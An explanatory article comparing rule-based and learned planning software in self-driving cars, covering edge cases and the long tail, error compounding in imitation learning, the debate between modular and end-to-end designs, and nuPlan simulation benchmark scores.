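# Edge cases in learned and rule-based self-driving software

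## How driving software is built and what an edge case is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the sensors and software that together do all of the driving within set limits, with no human driver watching the road. Its best-known use is in robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers in some cities. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

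Engineers usually divide the driving task into stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning software (the planner) chooses the car's path and speed, which a controller turns into steering and braking. A rule-based planner makes decisions using hand-written rules, searches and cost functions (formulas that score possible moves). A learned planner learns to make them from recorded driving or by trial and error in simulation. Over roughly the past decade, companies have moved from rule-based towards learned planners. How much this helps in rare situations is disputed, since they have no hand-written rules and few recorded examples.

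### One parked van, four designs

A self-driving car on a two-lane street might come up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane with the hazard lights on. The car can only pass by using the oncoming lane.

In a system made wholly of hand-written rules, laser and camera readings enter, and code that an engineer wrote groups the laser points into a van-sized block and computes that its speed is zero. The planner then scores candidate moves. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, the paper behind the nuPlan driving dataset and benchmark, describe this classical approach as optimisation: designers write a cost function, and the software searches for the path with the lowest cost. A toy version for the van might be

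cost = a × (speed lost) + b × (distance from the lane's centre) + c × (closeness to other road users)

Suppose that waiting behind the van loses 10 metres per second and has no other penalty, while passing it means straying 3 metres and a closeness score of 2. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, the cost is 10 for waiting and 8 for passing, so the car passes. If b is 3, the cost of passing rises to 11, so the car waits. An engineer chose b and can find it in the code. However, Karnchanachari and colleagues note that a cost function that yields human-like driving is hard to write, and that teams put enormous effort into tuning it.

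A modular stack separates perception, prediction and planning, and each part may be learned or hand-written. A common arrangement joins learned perception and prediction to a rule-based planner. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Andreas Look (2026) attached sixteen textbook planners to the learned perception of UniAD, a research model. The planner receives the road users that UniAD has detected, with forecasts for the next six seconds, a prediction of the space that vehicles will occupy, a mask of the drivable road, the car's own motion, and a command to go left, right or straight. It returns a path of six points, spaced half a second apart, that covers three seconds of driving.

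How the car handles the van then depends largely on one of Look's rules. The planner marks standing objects as obstacles on a grid, and the path search finds a route around them. The path search ignores a stopped vehicle that sits in the middle of the lane and points along it, because such a vehicle may only be waiting in traffic. The next stage, which sets speed and sideways offset, deals with it instead. A van with two wheels on the kerb is therefore handled by different code from a van squarely in the lane. UniAD's training determined whether the van was detected at all, and Look's rule determined what to do about it. Some of the planner's numbers also come from data, since Look tuned the cost weights by random search on 120 recorded scenes. The hazard lights and open rear doors never reach the planner, because its inputs don't include them.

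Developers train an end-to-end model as a whole to turn sensor data, such as camera images, into a planned path. Training adjusts every layer of the network, including those that process raw images, to reduce either the gap between the model's path and the one a human driver took or the penalties the model receives in simulation. Nobody writes a rule for when to pass a van, but if the drivers in the recordings mostly slowed, looked and went round, the model will probably do something similar. Those drivers shaped its behaviour, as did the staff who selected the recordings and chose the measure of error.

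End-to-end models often contain separate modules. UniAD has modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting and occupancy, and its learned planner uses their internal features, while Look's planners use finished outputs. "End-to-end" describes how engineers train a model and "modular" describes how they divide it, so one system can be both. Look's paper opens with a case similar to the van example, in which a car is stopped 20 metres ahead. UniAD's learned planner keeps going and hits it after four seconds, while the best textbook planner, using the same perception output, passes it on the left. This was one simulated run of a research model trained on far less driving than any company's fleet records, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often commercial systems have it.

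A hybrid system adds hand-written rules that choose among a learned planner's proposals, check them or correct them. The learned planner proposes a path around the van. A checker tests whether the path touches a detected object, demands more grip than the tyres have, or breaks a traffic law, and if it fails the system takes another proposal or brakes. Recorded drivers supplied the manoeuvre and engineers hold a veto over it. The veto can fail in either direction: a rule against crossing a solid centre line would keep the car behind the van all afternoon, while a collision check has no effect on a van that perception missed. UniAD has a corrective step of its own, an optimiser that pushes the path away from space it predicts to be occupied, and that step was part of the planner that hit the standing car. (Karnchanachari and colleagues use "hybrid" more widely, and include systems in which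 a classical planner generates candidates for a learned model to rank.)

### What the companies run

Deployed systems mix these designs, and no modern robotaxi was purely rule-based. Karnchanachari and colleagues wrote in 2024 that machine learning had replaced handcrafted methods in perception and prediction, while planning lagged behind. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, the host recalls the driving software of 2017 as huge hand-coded programs with cases for things like double-parked cars. Alex Kendall, the chief executive of the British company Wayve, says in the interview that its established rivals do use deep learning, perhaps in every component, but join the components by hand. When people call an older robotaxi rule-based, the term can sensibly apply only to its planner.

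Most of what is known about the software companies run now comes from their own descriptions, which also serve to sell a product. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model, trained end to end, that still produces readable intermediate results such as objects and road elements. It also describes a separate layer on the car that verifies each path the model generates. By August 2026 Waymo was calling that layer "AI-based" while saying that it holds every path to hard physical limits and traffic laws, so the layer now seems to be partly learned and partly rule-based. It is hard to judge from outside how independent the layer is. In the 2025 account, the component that generates the car's path also generates signals for validating it.

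Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving technology to carmakers, also combines learned and hand-written parts. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, plus a hand-written set of safety rules, RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), that encodes principles the company thinks need no learning. In January 2026 its chief executive announced another layer, above the one that computes paths, for slower reasoning about context (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*). General Motors now uses the same label, and its *Compound AI* describes end-to-end learning with constraints, basic physics and rules of the road built in.

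Tesla's Full Self-Driving software became end-to-end with version 12, according to the review *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Tesla describes it as one network from sensors to controls. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, the company's AI chief cites a brief move into an empty oncoming lane, the maneuver needed in the van example, as a judgment the network can learn from human drivers. Wayve also uses a single large network to turn sensor input into motion, and it advertises in *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* that its software needs no high-definition maps. The rides it launched with Uber in London in September 2026 are supervised (Wayve, 2026), so they fall outside the definition of an ADS given above.

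These companies disagree about how useful the added rules are. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that attempts to join a rules-based stack to a learned one often get "the worst of both worlds", or just add cost and complexity. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risk, because even the largest models still hallucinate, meaning that they produce confident errors. Kendall partly agrees, saying that Wayve cannot simply add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, and that the architecture has to be safe by design. The two seem to disagree about whether a hand-written rule stays correct in a situation its writer never imagined. A rule about collisions probably does, because two solid objects can never occupy the same space. A rule about lane markings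 is less robust, because a car may have to cross a line to get around a parked van.

### Edge cases, the long tail and brittleness

An edge case is a situation too rare for the designers to have written a rule for it or for the training data to cover it well, so whether a situation is an edge case depends on the system. The nuPlan recordings include regular double parking in Boston, so a planner trained on them has examples of vans like the one above. Karnchanachari and colleagues left out heavy rain and night driving because both would have degraded their automatic labelling, so the same planner would have no example of a double-parked van at midnight. Some edge cases are strange in themselves. Waymo's 2025 post mentions a burning vehicle on the road ahead where the lanes are physically clear. A planner that looks only for free space would drive past the fire. Kendall's example, from a drive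 on the day of the interview, was a road worker unrolling something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing, with no intention of stepping out.

The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together come up regularly. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd event, and each happens once in 10 million miles of driving. A car would then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet 200 a week, but it would meet any particular kind only about once in five weeks, so there are few examples to learn from. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week and handle "one in a million events" weekly.

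Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance, often without warning, when a system leaves the conditions it was built for. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people and technical systems work together, and particularly from David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) traces the definition to a 2006 work on resilience in organisations and draws on how materials fail under stress. Every system has a range of conditions it can handle. At the boundary of that range, its performance may collapse, or it may stretch by drawing on new resources, an ability Woods calls graceful extensibility.

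Two of Woods's points apply to cars, though the paper does not discuss cars. Events at the boundary do not fit the model on which the designers built the system, and such events are not necessarily rare. A fleet may handle a rare cut-in on the freeway without trouble and fail at something fairly common that its designers had pictured wrongly. The people in charge of a system also generally underestimate how brittle it is, because workers on the spot anticipate trouble and fill the gaps, which hides the need for their help.

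Driverless cars have safeguards for situations at the limits of what their software can handle. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which the developer allows the system to drive. Excluding snow from the ODD avoids snow-related edge cases, provided that the software notices when snow begins. The minimal risk condition (MRC) is the stable stopped state that the system seeks when it cannot or should not go on, such as a halt at the kerb. Stopping can still be dangerous. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. A car that stops in its lane can also become an obstacle to other traffic.

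In remote assistance, people at a distance respond to a driverless car's queries or suggest a path, while the software on board keeps doing the driving. For example, a car behind a van might send its camera images to a remote worker, who reports whether the van is parked or queueing. If it is parked, the car goes round. The passenger notices a pause of some seconds, but crash counts don't include the event.

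### Reduced or relocated

The move to learned planners may have reduced brittleness in edge cases, meaning fewer failures per mile in rare situations. It may also, or instead, have relocated that brittleness, so that failures now happen in different situations than before.

One possibility is that edge cases move to other situations. A planner trained on millions of ordinary encounters may handle double-parked vans better than any rule did, but do badly in situations with few recordings, such as the moments after a crash or a scene that looks like ordinary traffic but falls under a special law. Hand-written rules also fail in these situations if nobody thought of them, so showing that edge cases have moved requires evidence about both designs.

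Failures could also move to the interfaces between software components. In an early modular stack, components passed lists to one another, and the information about the van's hazard lights was lost in one of these handoffs. Waymo says that its model passes richer learned signals between components, which ought to help prevent that kind of loss. But a hybrid adds an interface between the learned planner and whatever checks it. The checker can reject a good path, or approve a bad one because it makes the same error as the planner.

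The last place is among the people who support the cars, who are the remote assistants, the staff who fetch stranded vehicles, and the police officers and firefighters who find one in their way. The danger here is what Woods calls saturation, when current demands have used up a unit's capacity to respond. Ten assistants can serve a large fleet for months if the cars get stuck one at a time. If many cars get stuck for the same reason in the same minute, the queue grows and the cars wait where they stopped, which may be in front of a fire station.

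Crash rates alone would miss much of this, such as a car blocking an ambulance without hitting anything. Recall filings, crash reports and complaints describe what a car did but rarely identify the software component that failed. When a company or an investigator has stated a cause, that statement is evidence about the design. Otherwise, blaming a learned planner or a hand-written rule means inferring the cause from the car's behaviour and from what the company had said about its software at the time.

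## Why rare events are hard for hand-written rules and for learned models

Rare situations cause trouble for both kinds of planner, but the failures arise in different ways and need different repairs.

### Rules: combinations, conflicts and priorities

Suppose the right way to treat the parked van depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a car is coming, whether the lane line is solid, and whether anyone is sitting in the van. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so 20 of them give 2^20, or 1,048,576. Engineers write far fewer rules than that, each based on only a few conditions. A rule that uses three of the 20 gives the same result for all 131,072 combinations of the other 17, so it is wrong wherever one of those 17 matters.

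The objects in these combinations can all be ordinary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Koopman adds the case of a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

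Rules also conflict. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. One rule forbids entering the junction and another requires the car to avoid a collision. The paper concludes that correctness is "a concept defined by its exceptions", and measures risk instead of trying to verify that the car always behaves correctly.

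Engineers settle conflicts between rules by ranking the rules or by weighting them in a cost function. They tune the weights mostly on ordinary driving, where leaving the lane is nearly always a mistake, so a high weight on lane-keeping makes sense. In the van example, with b = 3, waiting had a cost of 10 and passing had a cost of 11, so the car waited. If the van catches fire, the costs stay the same because the formula has no term for fire, and the car still stops just behind the van.

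Look describes a similar case in simulation. It tuned the textbook planners on ordinary recorded scenes, then used them unchanged in a simulator where some cars steer straight at the test vehicle. UniAD's learned planner accelerated away from one such car. A textbook planner tested in the same scenario slowed down, which is usually safer, and was hit.

Hand-written code can also fail on odd inputs unrelated to traffic. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) reports that testers who fed robots abnormal data found programs that mishandled infinite values, stale readings and clocks that ran backwards. One robot that received an infinite joint angle began windmilling unsafely. In all these cases, though, an engineer can find the faulty line and change it.

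### Imitation: how small errors compound

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to match a human driver's recorded actions. The recordings contain only situations the human got into, but once the model is driving, its own choices determine what comes next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound by Ross and Bagnell on what this can cost. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the probability that the model chooses differently from the expert in situations that the expert's own driving reaches. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

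extra cost ≤ T² × ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the model would make only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes on average.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The model makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1), and if it never recovers, every remaining step also counts as a mistake. Over 100 steps, the expected total is about 4.9, which is about half the bound but nearly 50 times 0.1. In a car, the model might drift a little further right than any recorded driver did. The camera view then differs from the training images, so the model's next choice is less reliable and the drift grows.

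Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The developers let the model drive, record the situations it gets into, ask an expert what to do in each, add the answers to the training data and train again. After several rounds the data cover the model's own mistakes. If the model then errs with probability ε in the situations that it reaches by itself, the bound becomes

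extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. With u = 1, the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. A driver can correct a small drift within a second or two, so u is small for drifting. But nobody can undo a collision, and in the worst case u is as large as T and the bound returns to 10. Many edge cases leave little time to recover, so this kind of correction probably helps least where mistakes are most dangerous.

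The squared bound describes a worst case, and theorists disagree about when it applies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain behaviour cloning can reduce the growth to linear in T. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the model can represent that behaviour and uses the same parameters at every step. Training must also use log loss, which penalises the model more when it gave the expert's action a lower probability.

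*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) objects that such guarantees require a match with the expert that is feasible for discrete choices, such as the next word in a sentence, but not for continuous ones. The paper constructs systems with continuous actions in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the systems themselves damp out disturbances. This result seems closer to driving, since steering and braking are continuous, but it concerns specially constructed systems. In the paper's simulations, diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise step by step, did better, as did policies that commit to several actions at once. Many driving models already work in one of these ways.

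Experiments suggest that the problem persists in current models. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six end-to-end models on ordinary junction turns. On NAVSIM, a largely open-loop benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded frames, the four models with a score planned 86–95% of turns successfully. In closed loop, where the model's plans move a simulated car and change what it meets next, the six passed 36% of turns on average and the best passed 68%. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction made three models fail about a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while a sideways shift of 5 centimetres had almost no effect. Turns are among the most common manoeuvres, but the car's exact heading inside the junction was rare because no recorded driver had let it go wrong in that way.

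Gao and colleagues also trained a lane-keeping model to turn. Its pass rate in one simulator rose from 19% to 51% after training on driving logs, and to 76% after DAgger. Training on corrections of the model's own mistakes explains only part of the gain. Without the samples from situations that the model had reached itself, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 points, depending on the simulator. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports the same mismatch in another model, which had closer calls in closed-loop driving than its training data contained.

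### Copying the wrong cue

Recorded driving shows what the driver did but not why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. Such a model matches the recordings very well but never starts to brake on the road, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

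More information can therefore make driving worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce simulator results for two models that were identical except that only one received the car's recent path. That model predicted held-out recordings better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with a wide spread). Recent motion predicts the next action well in recordings because drivers mostly keep doing what they are already doing.

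The same weakness appears in a far larger model. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, an Nvidia model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, by placing stationary obstacles in front of the car. The car ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of sampled plans. A simple decoder could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal representation, so perception had not failed. Removing the record of the car's own recent motion changed its planned progress along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Recorded driving would not have exposed the fault, because human drivers rarely drive straight at a stationary object. On recorded scenes, only 2.5% of the model's plans touched one.

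*Driving The Long Tail* (2026), by Mobileye's technology chief and chief executive, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, describes a model that decides whether to stop or go by watching the surrounding drivers instead of the actual cause. In ordinary traffic those drivers are nearly always right, so the model usually makes the correct decision. It can fail when a neighbouring driver runs a red light or when there are no other drivers. These cases, which could correct the model, are scarce in the training data.

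### What retraining changes

An engineer who edits a rule about parked vans knows which rule has changed and can trace any side effects through the code. Retraining adjusts a very large number of parameters together, and each of them can affect many behaviours. New data meant to improve driving near vans may also alter what the car does at roundabouts, and retraining doesn't produce a list of such changes.

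A low average error can hide failures on rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, a scene with some tiny probability p. Failing there every time adds only about p to the average error that training tries to reduce. A new version of the system could therefore become much worse at this scene while its average score improved.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues show how loosely training and behaviour can be connected. They pushed the car off its line in simulated turns and trained the model on the way back. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, against 14 for a control version, but drove normal turns no better. A control that trained for twice as long, with no new data, passed 9 percentage points more of the turns on one benchmark, an improvement the developers could not have predicted from the data.

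Koopman warns that retraining may fail to remove unwanted driving behavior and suspects that end-to-end learning is the reason, but calls this speculation. In a mailing-list message (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025), Koopman also says that every software update potentially invalidates earlier driving experience, which matters for any attempt to prove safety by counting miles.

### The arithmetic of the tail

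The usual answer to these problems is to collect more driving data, but how far that helps depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. In the earlier example, a thousand kinds of odd event each happen once in 10 million miles. A million kinds that each happen once in 10 billion miles would give the same total rate, one event every 10,000 miles. If N is the number of kinds, m the average miles between events of one kind and M the miles driven, the expected number of kinds seen at least once is N × (1 − e^(−M/m)).

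| Miles driven | Seen out of 1,000 kinds | Seen out of 1,000,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 95 | 100 |
| 10 million | 632 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | nearly all | 9,950 (1%) |
| 10 billion | all | 632,000 (63%) |

Suppose that events causing trouble occur once every 10,000 miles, and that developers perfectly fix every kind they have seen. If there are a thousand kinds, 100 million miles of data would leave one event in more than 200 million miles. If there are a million kinds, the same data would leave one event every 10,100 miles. More data therefore helps much only if there are few enough kinds of rare event, or if the model handles kinds it has never seen. Koopman used a similar example in 2018, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing could run into a limit for this reason.

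Nobody knows which shape the real tail has, but how often events repeat gives a hint. In both worlds, a million miles produces about 100 events. About five of them repeat an earlier kind if there are a thousand kinds, and almost none do if there are a million. Waymo researchers have measured the total amount of rare driving but not the number of kinds. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of logs for long-tail scenes. An automatic filter kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers cut that to about 0.03%, or roughly 2,000 miles. The researchers sorted the scenes into 11 broad groups, such as construction and debris, which are too coarse to show whether individual events repeat.

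Fixing even a thousand kinds of rare failure can take years. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, imagine 1,000 unsolved cases, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour of driving, and a million cars that each drive an hour a day. Cutting failures tenfold means fixing 900 cases, which they estimate would take about three years at one case a day. But as developers fix cases, the remaining ones turn up less often, so on the same assumptions the job would take a little over six years.

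Seeing an event once may also not be enough to learn it. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) analyse a small neural network that sees mostly common examples with two equally valid answers, plus many rare examples with one right answer each. Each common example shows only one of its valid answers, so the common examples keep pushing the network in random directions. The data needed to outweigh this noise for a rare case with probability p grow as 1/p², so a case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. For a heavy tail, their formula implies that cutting the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would take 10^20 times as much data. However, their proof allows the right answer for each rare example to be set independently at random, so the network cannot generalise from one rare case to another. Supporters of end-to-end learning rely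 on that ability, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that their result does not rule out end-to-end learning.

### End-to-end learning or separate modules

Generalisation can help a model more than extra data. In the earlier example, the model has seen 1% of a million kinds of event and meets one it can't handle every 10,100 miles. If it could also handle nine in ten of the kinds it has never seen, that distance would rise to about 101,000 miles. Without generalisation, a hundred times more driving would raise it only to 27,000 miles.

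Supporters of end-to-end learning give several reasons to expect this. Xu and colleagues point out that such models need less human labelling of intermediate concepts, which makes them easier to scale up. They can also build on large language models that handle images and have general knowledge from far more than driving. A test fleet may never have recorded a loose horse on a road, but this kind of model's other training data probably included horses. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who oppose pure end-to-end driving, describe another argument for it, Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with enough scale eventually beat hand-designed ones.

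A modular stack can also lose information between perception and planning, as with the van's hazard lights. *Autonomous decisions*, by the two Mobileye executives, accepts this and calls it bias, meaning an error that more data cannot remove. It argues that an end-to-end model has less bias but more variance, so it fits the data it has seen and does worse on cases it has not seen. It adds that the car's computer limits the size of the network, so an end-to-end model also has some bias.

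Gao and colleagues tested models on ordinary turns, not rare events, and found mixed evidence of generalisation. On average, models passed 64% of turns in the simulator their developers had used for training or reporting, but 36% in the other two, which suggests poor transfer between simulators even on ordinary turns. However, after the researchers corrected the lane-keeping model in one simulator only, it improved from 11% to 56% in another and from 3% to 47% in a third.

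Mobileye's main argument for separate modules is that they need less data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of farm vehicles, which appear at the side of the road much more often than directly ahead. A perception module can learn from every farm vehicle in view, whereas a model that learns only from the driver's actions learns little from one that didn't affect the driving. They also argue that a system should calculate whatever can be calculated exactly, as ChatGPT does when it uses a short program for a long multiplication.

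The Mobileye executives concede that supporters of end-to-end learning have an answer to the farm-vehicle example. A single network can also output a description of the car's surroundings and learn from labelled vehicles while still being end-to-end.

Safety checks are a stronger argument for hand-written rules, because a rule against collisions applies whatever the object is. Koopman's 2018 design pairs a "doer", which may be a learned model, with a simple "checker" written by traditional methods. The checker triggers a safety response when the car leaves a conservatively defined region of safe states. Cercola and colleagues offer some support for this approach. They left the trained model Alpamayo-1.5 unchanged and added a hand-designed penalty that pushed its plans away from the obstacle. When the penalty used the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that hit the obstacle fell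 from 58.1% to 14.5%. At new sites, the exact position cut the share from 65.0% to 6.0%. An estimate taken from the model's internal representation did nearly as well, cutting it to 11.7%. This suggests that the model already had useful information about the obstacle's position, which the hand-written penalty brought into its planning.

But a rule-based checker has the same problems as other hand-written rules. For example, a strict ban on running red lights would keep a car stopped in the path of a runaway truck. The checker also relies on perception, and Koopman's slide on validating each part of a self-driving system has only question marks beside the parts based on machine learning.

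Supporters of modular systems reply that end-to-end systems have hand-written parts too. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those recordings from its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that the hand-written code and its bugs have moved from the car to the preparation of the data, where mistakes may be harder to find. They also argued in 2024 that Waymo had proved an engineered system could be safe enough, while nobody had proved this for a system that relied only on more data. But Waymo described its system in 2025 as a hybrid, so its record is now better evidence about hybrids than about hand-joined modules.

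Mobileye's current method also depends on learning, but it concentrates the data on failures. Its Meteor tool looks for a recurring failure, describes the type of scene in words (such as a motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic), then finds or generates many variations and trains on them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the tail of rare cases is huge but can be listed with the right tools. Koopman says there are too many cases to catch them all. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one kind of case. If a model trained on fifty fallen motorcyclists generalises to fallen cyclists and scooter riders, a million kinds may shrink to a few thousand. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) excludes "black swans", unrepeatable combinations that nobody can realistically train for.

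For the remaining cases, Koopman points to the industry's existing practice of sending the problem to a remote assistant. The car must first detect that it needs help, which Koopman considers a huge technical challenge because learned models tend to be overconfident in situations their training did not cover.

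## Simulated driving with perfect perception: rule-based against learned planners

In a simulator, a rule-based planner and a learned one can drive the same scene with the same information. Researchers usually compare them on nuPlan, a benchmark that the robotaxi developer Motional built from recordings of real city driving.

### How nuPlan scores a drive

Karnchanachari and colleagues collected 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Software then labelled the position, size and speed of the road users in the recordings, using later frames as well as earlier ones. In each 15-second test scene, the planner receives these labels, a detailed map and a route, and returns a new path ten times a second. A controller turns the path into the simulated car's motion, so the test is closed loop.

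The other road users move in one of two ways. In non-reactive scenes they repeat their recorded movements, even if the test car is now in their way. In reactive scenes the other vehicles follow the centre of their lane and set their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 (pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the recording):

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

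Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it should keep, while a and δ are constants that an engineer sets. On an empty road the last term is zero, and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s*, the last term approaches 1 and the car slows down. The formula does not control steering, so an IDM car behind a double-parked van waits there indefinitely.

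Each scene gets a score between 0 and 1, which most papers multiply by 100:

score = penalties × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

A car that passes the van safely but brakes too sharply for comfort gets 14/16, or 87.5. If it hits the van, one of the penalties is 0, which makes the score 0. Leaving the road, driving against traffic and making hardly any progress also bring penalties. The planner's final score is the average over all scenes.

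### PDM-Closed and the result of 2023

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, introduced a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes that follows the route and takes their centre line as its path. It then forecasts the movement of other road users by assuming that each will keep its present speed and direction. Next it combines five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three positions (on the centre line or a metre to either side) to produce 15 options, using IDM to calculate the acceleration for each.

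The planner simulates four seconds of every option, using the same controller and vehicle model as the benchmark. It scores the results for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best option would cause a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

PDM-Closed may get past a van with two wheels on the kerb by choosing the option a metre to the left. A metre is not enough to pass a van squarely in the lane, and PDM-Closed has no option for changing lanes, so the car waits.

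Dauner and colleagues tested PDM-Closed on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes covering 14 common types. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92, and plain IDM, which considers only one speed and one position, scored 77. The best learned planner, PlanCNN, scored 72, and two others scored 55 and 50.

The main reason seems to be that the learned planners were trained to predict a human driver's path, not to drive. Dauner and colleagues built a small network, PDM-Open, which predicted the human's path better than any rival (an open-loop score of 86, against 42 for PDM-Closed). In closed loop it scored 54, because its small errors compounded until the car left the road. They combined the two planners into PDM-Hybrid, an early version of which won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The learned part of PDM-Hybrid corrects only the path more than two seconds ahead, which the controller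 never uses. When they let it correct the whole path, the reactive score fell from 92 to 58.

The map also helps a planner that follows lanes. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a learned planner only on data from Las Vegas. Its reactive score was 57 there, 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. PDM-Closed reads the lane's position and direction from the map, so driving on the left should be less of a change for it.

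However, some of PDM-Closed's lead came from the test itself. It picks its path using a scoring function that, as Dauner and colleagues say, closely resembles nuPlan's. The traffic in reactive scenes also drives by the same formula as PDM-Closed, and Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may unfairly favour an IDM planner. The recorded human drives scored 94 with replayed traffic but 80 with reactive traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed. A replayed drive cannot respond when the cars around it stop behaving as they did in the recording.

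### Newer planners and the "hard" scenes

Test14-hard is meant to be the difficult counterpart of Val14 and consists of scenes in which PDM-Closed did badly. Look compared published scores on both sets with those of the sixteen textbook planners, which this time received true object positions and nuPlan's map. The best of them was a lattice planner that follows the route. It generates many smooth paths with different sideways offsets, durations and final speeds, adds options for stopping and following, and chooses the collision-free option with the lowest penalty.

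The table also includes scores for PLUTO without its rules, from *G2DP* (2026), and for RAD, a rule-based planner that Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) describe in *RAD-LAD*. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner both learned by imitating human drivers. Diffusion Planner is a diffusion policy, and its "refined" version uses hand-written scoring rules to choose among variations of its path.

| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, replayed | Test14-hard, reactive |
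|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's lattice | rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| RAD | rules | – | 92.3 | – | 80.5 |
| PLUTO without rules | learned | 88.9 | 78.1 | 70.0 | 59.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| CaRL | learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| PLUTO with rules | hybrid | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | hybrid | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

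Which kind of planner scores better in hard scenes depends a good deal on how the simulator moves the traffic. With reactive traffic, the rule-based planners beat the learned ones, and the refined Diffusion Planner beats them all. With replayed traffic, Diffusion Planner without refinement scores 11 points higher than the rule-based PDM-Closed. Replayed cars leave room for the path the human took, which a good imitator will roughly follow. They also don't react if the planner's car does something else. Dauner and colleagues say this makes them unrealistically aggressive, while the reactive cars, controlled by IDM, are unrealistically passive.

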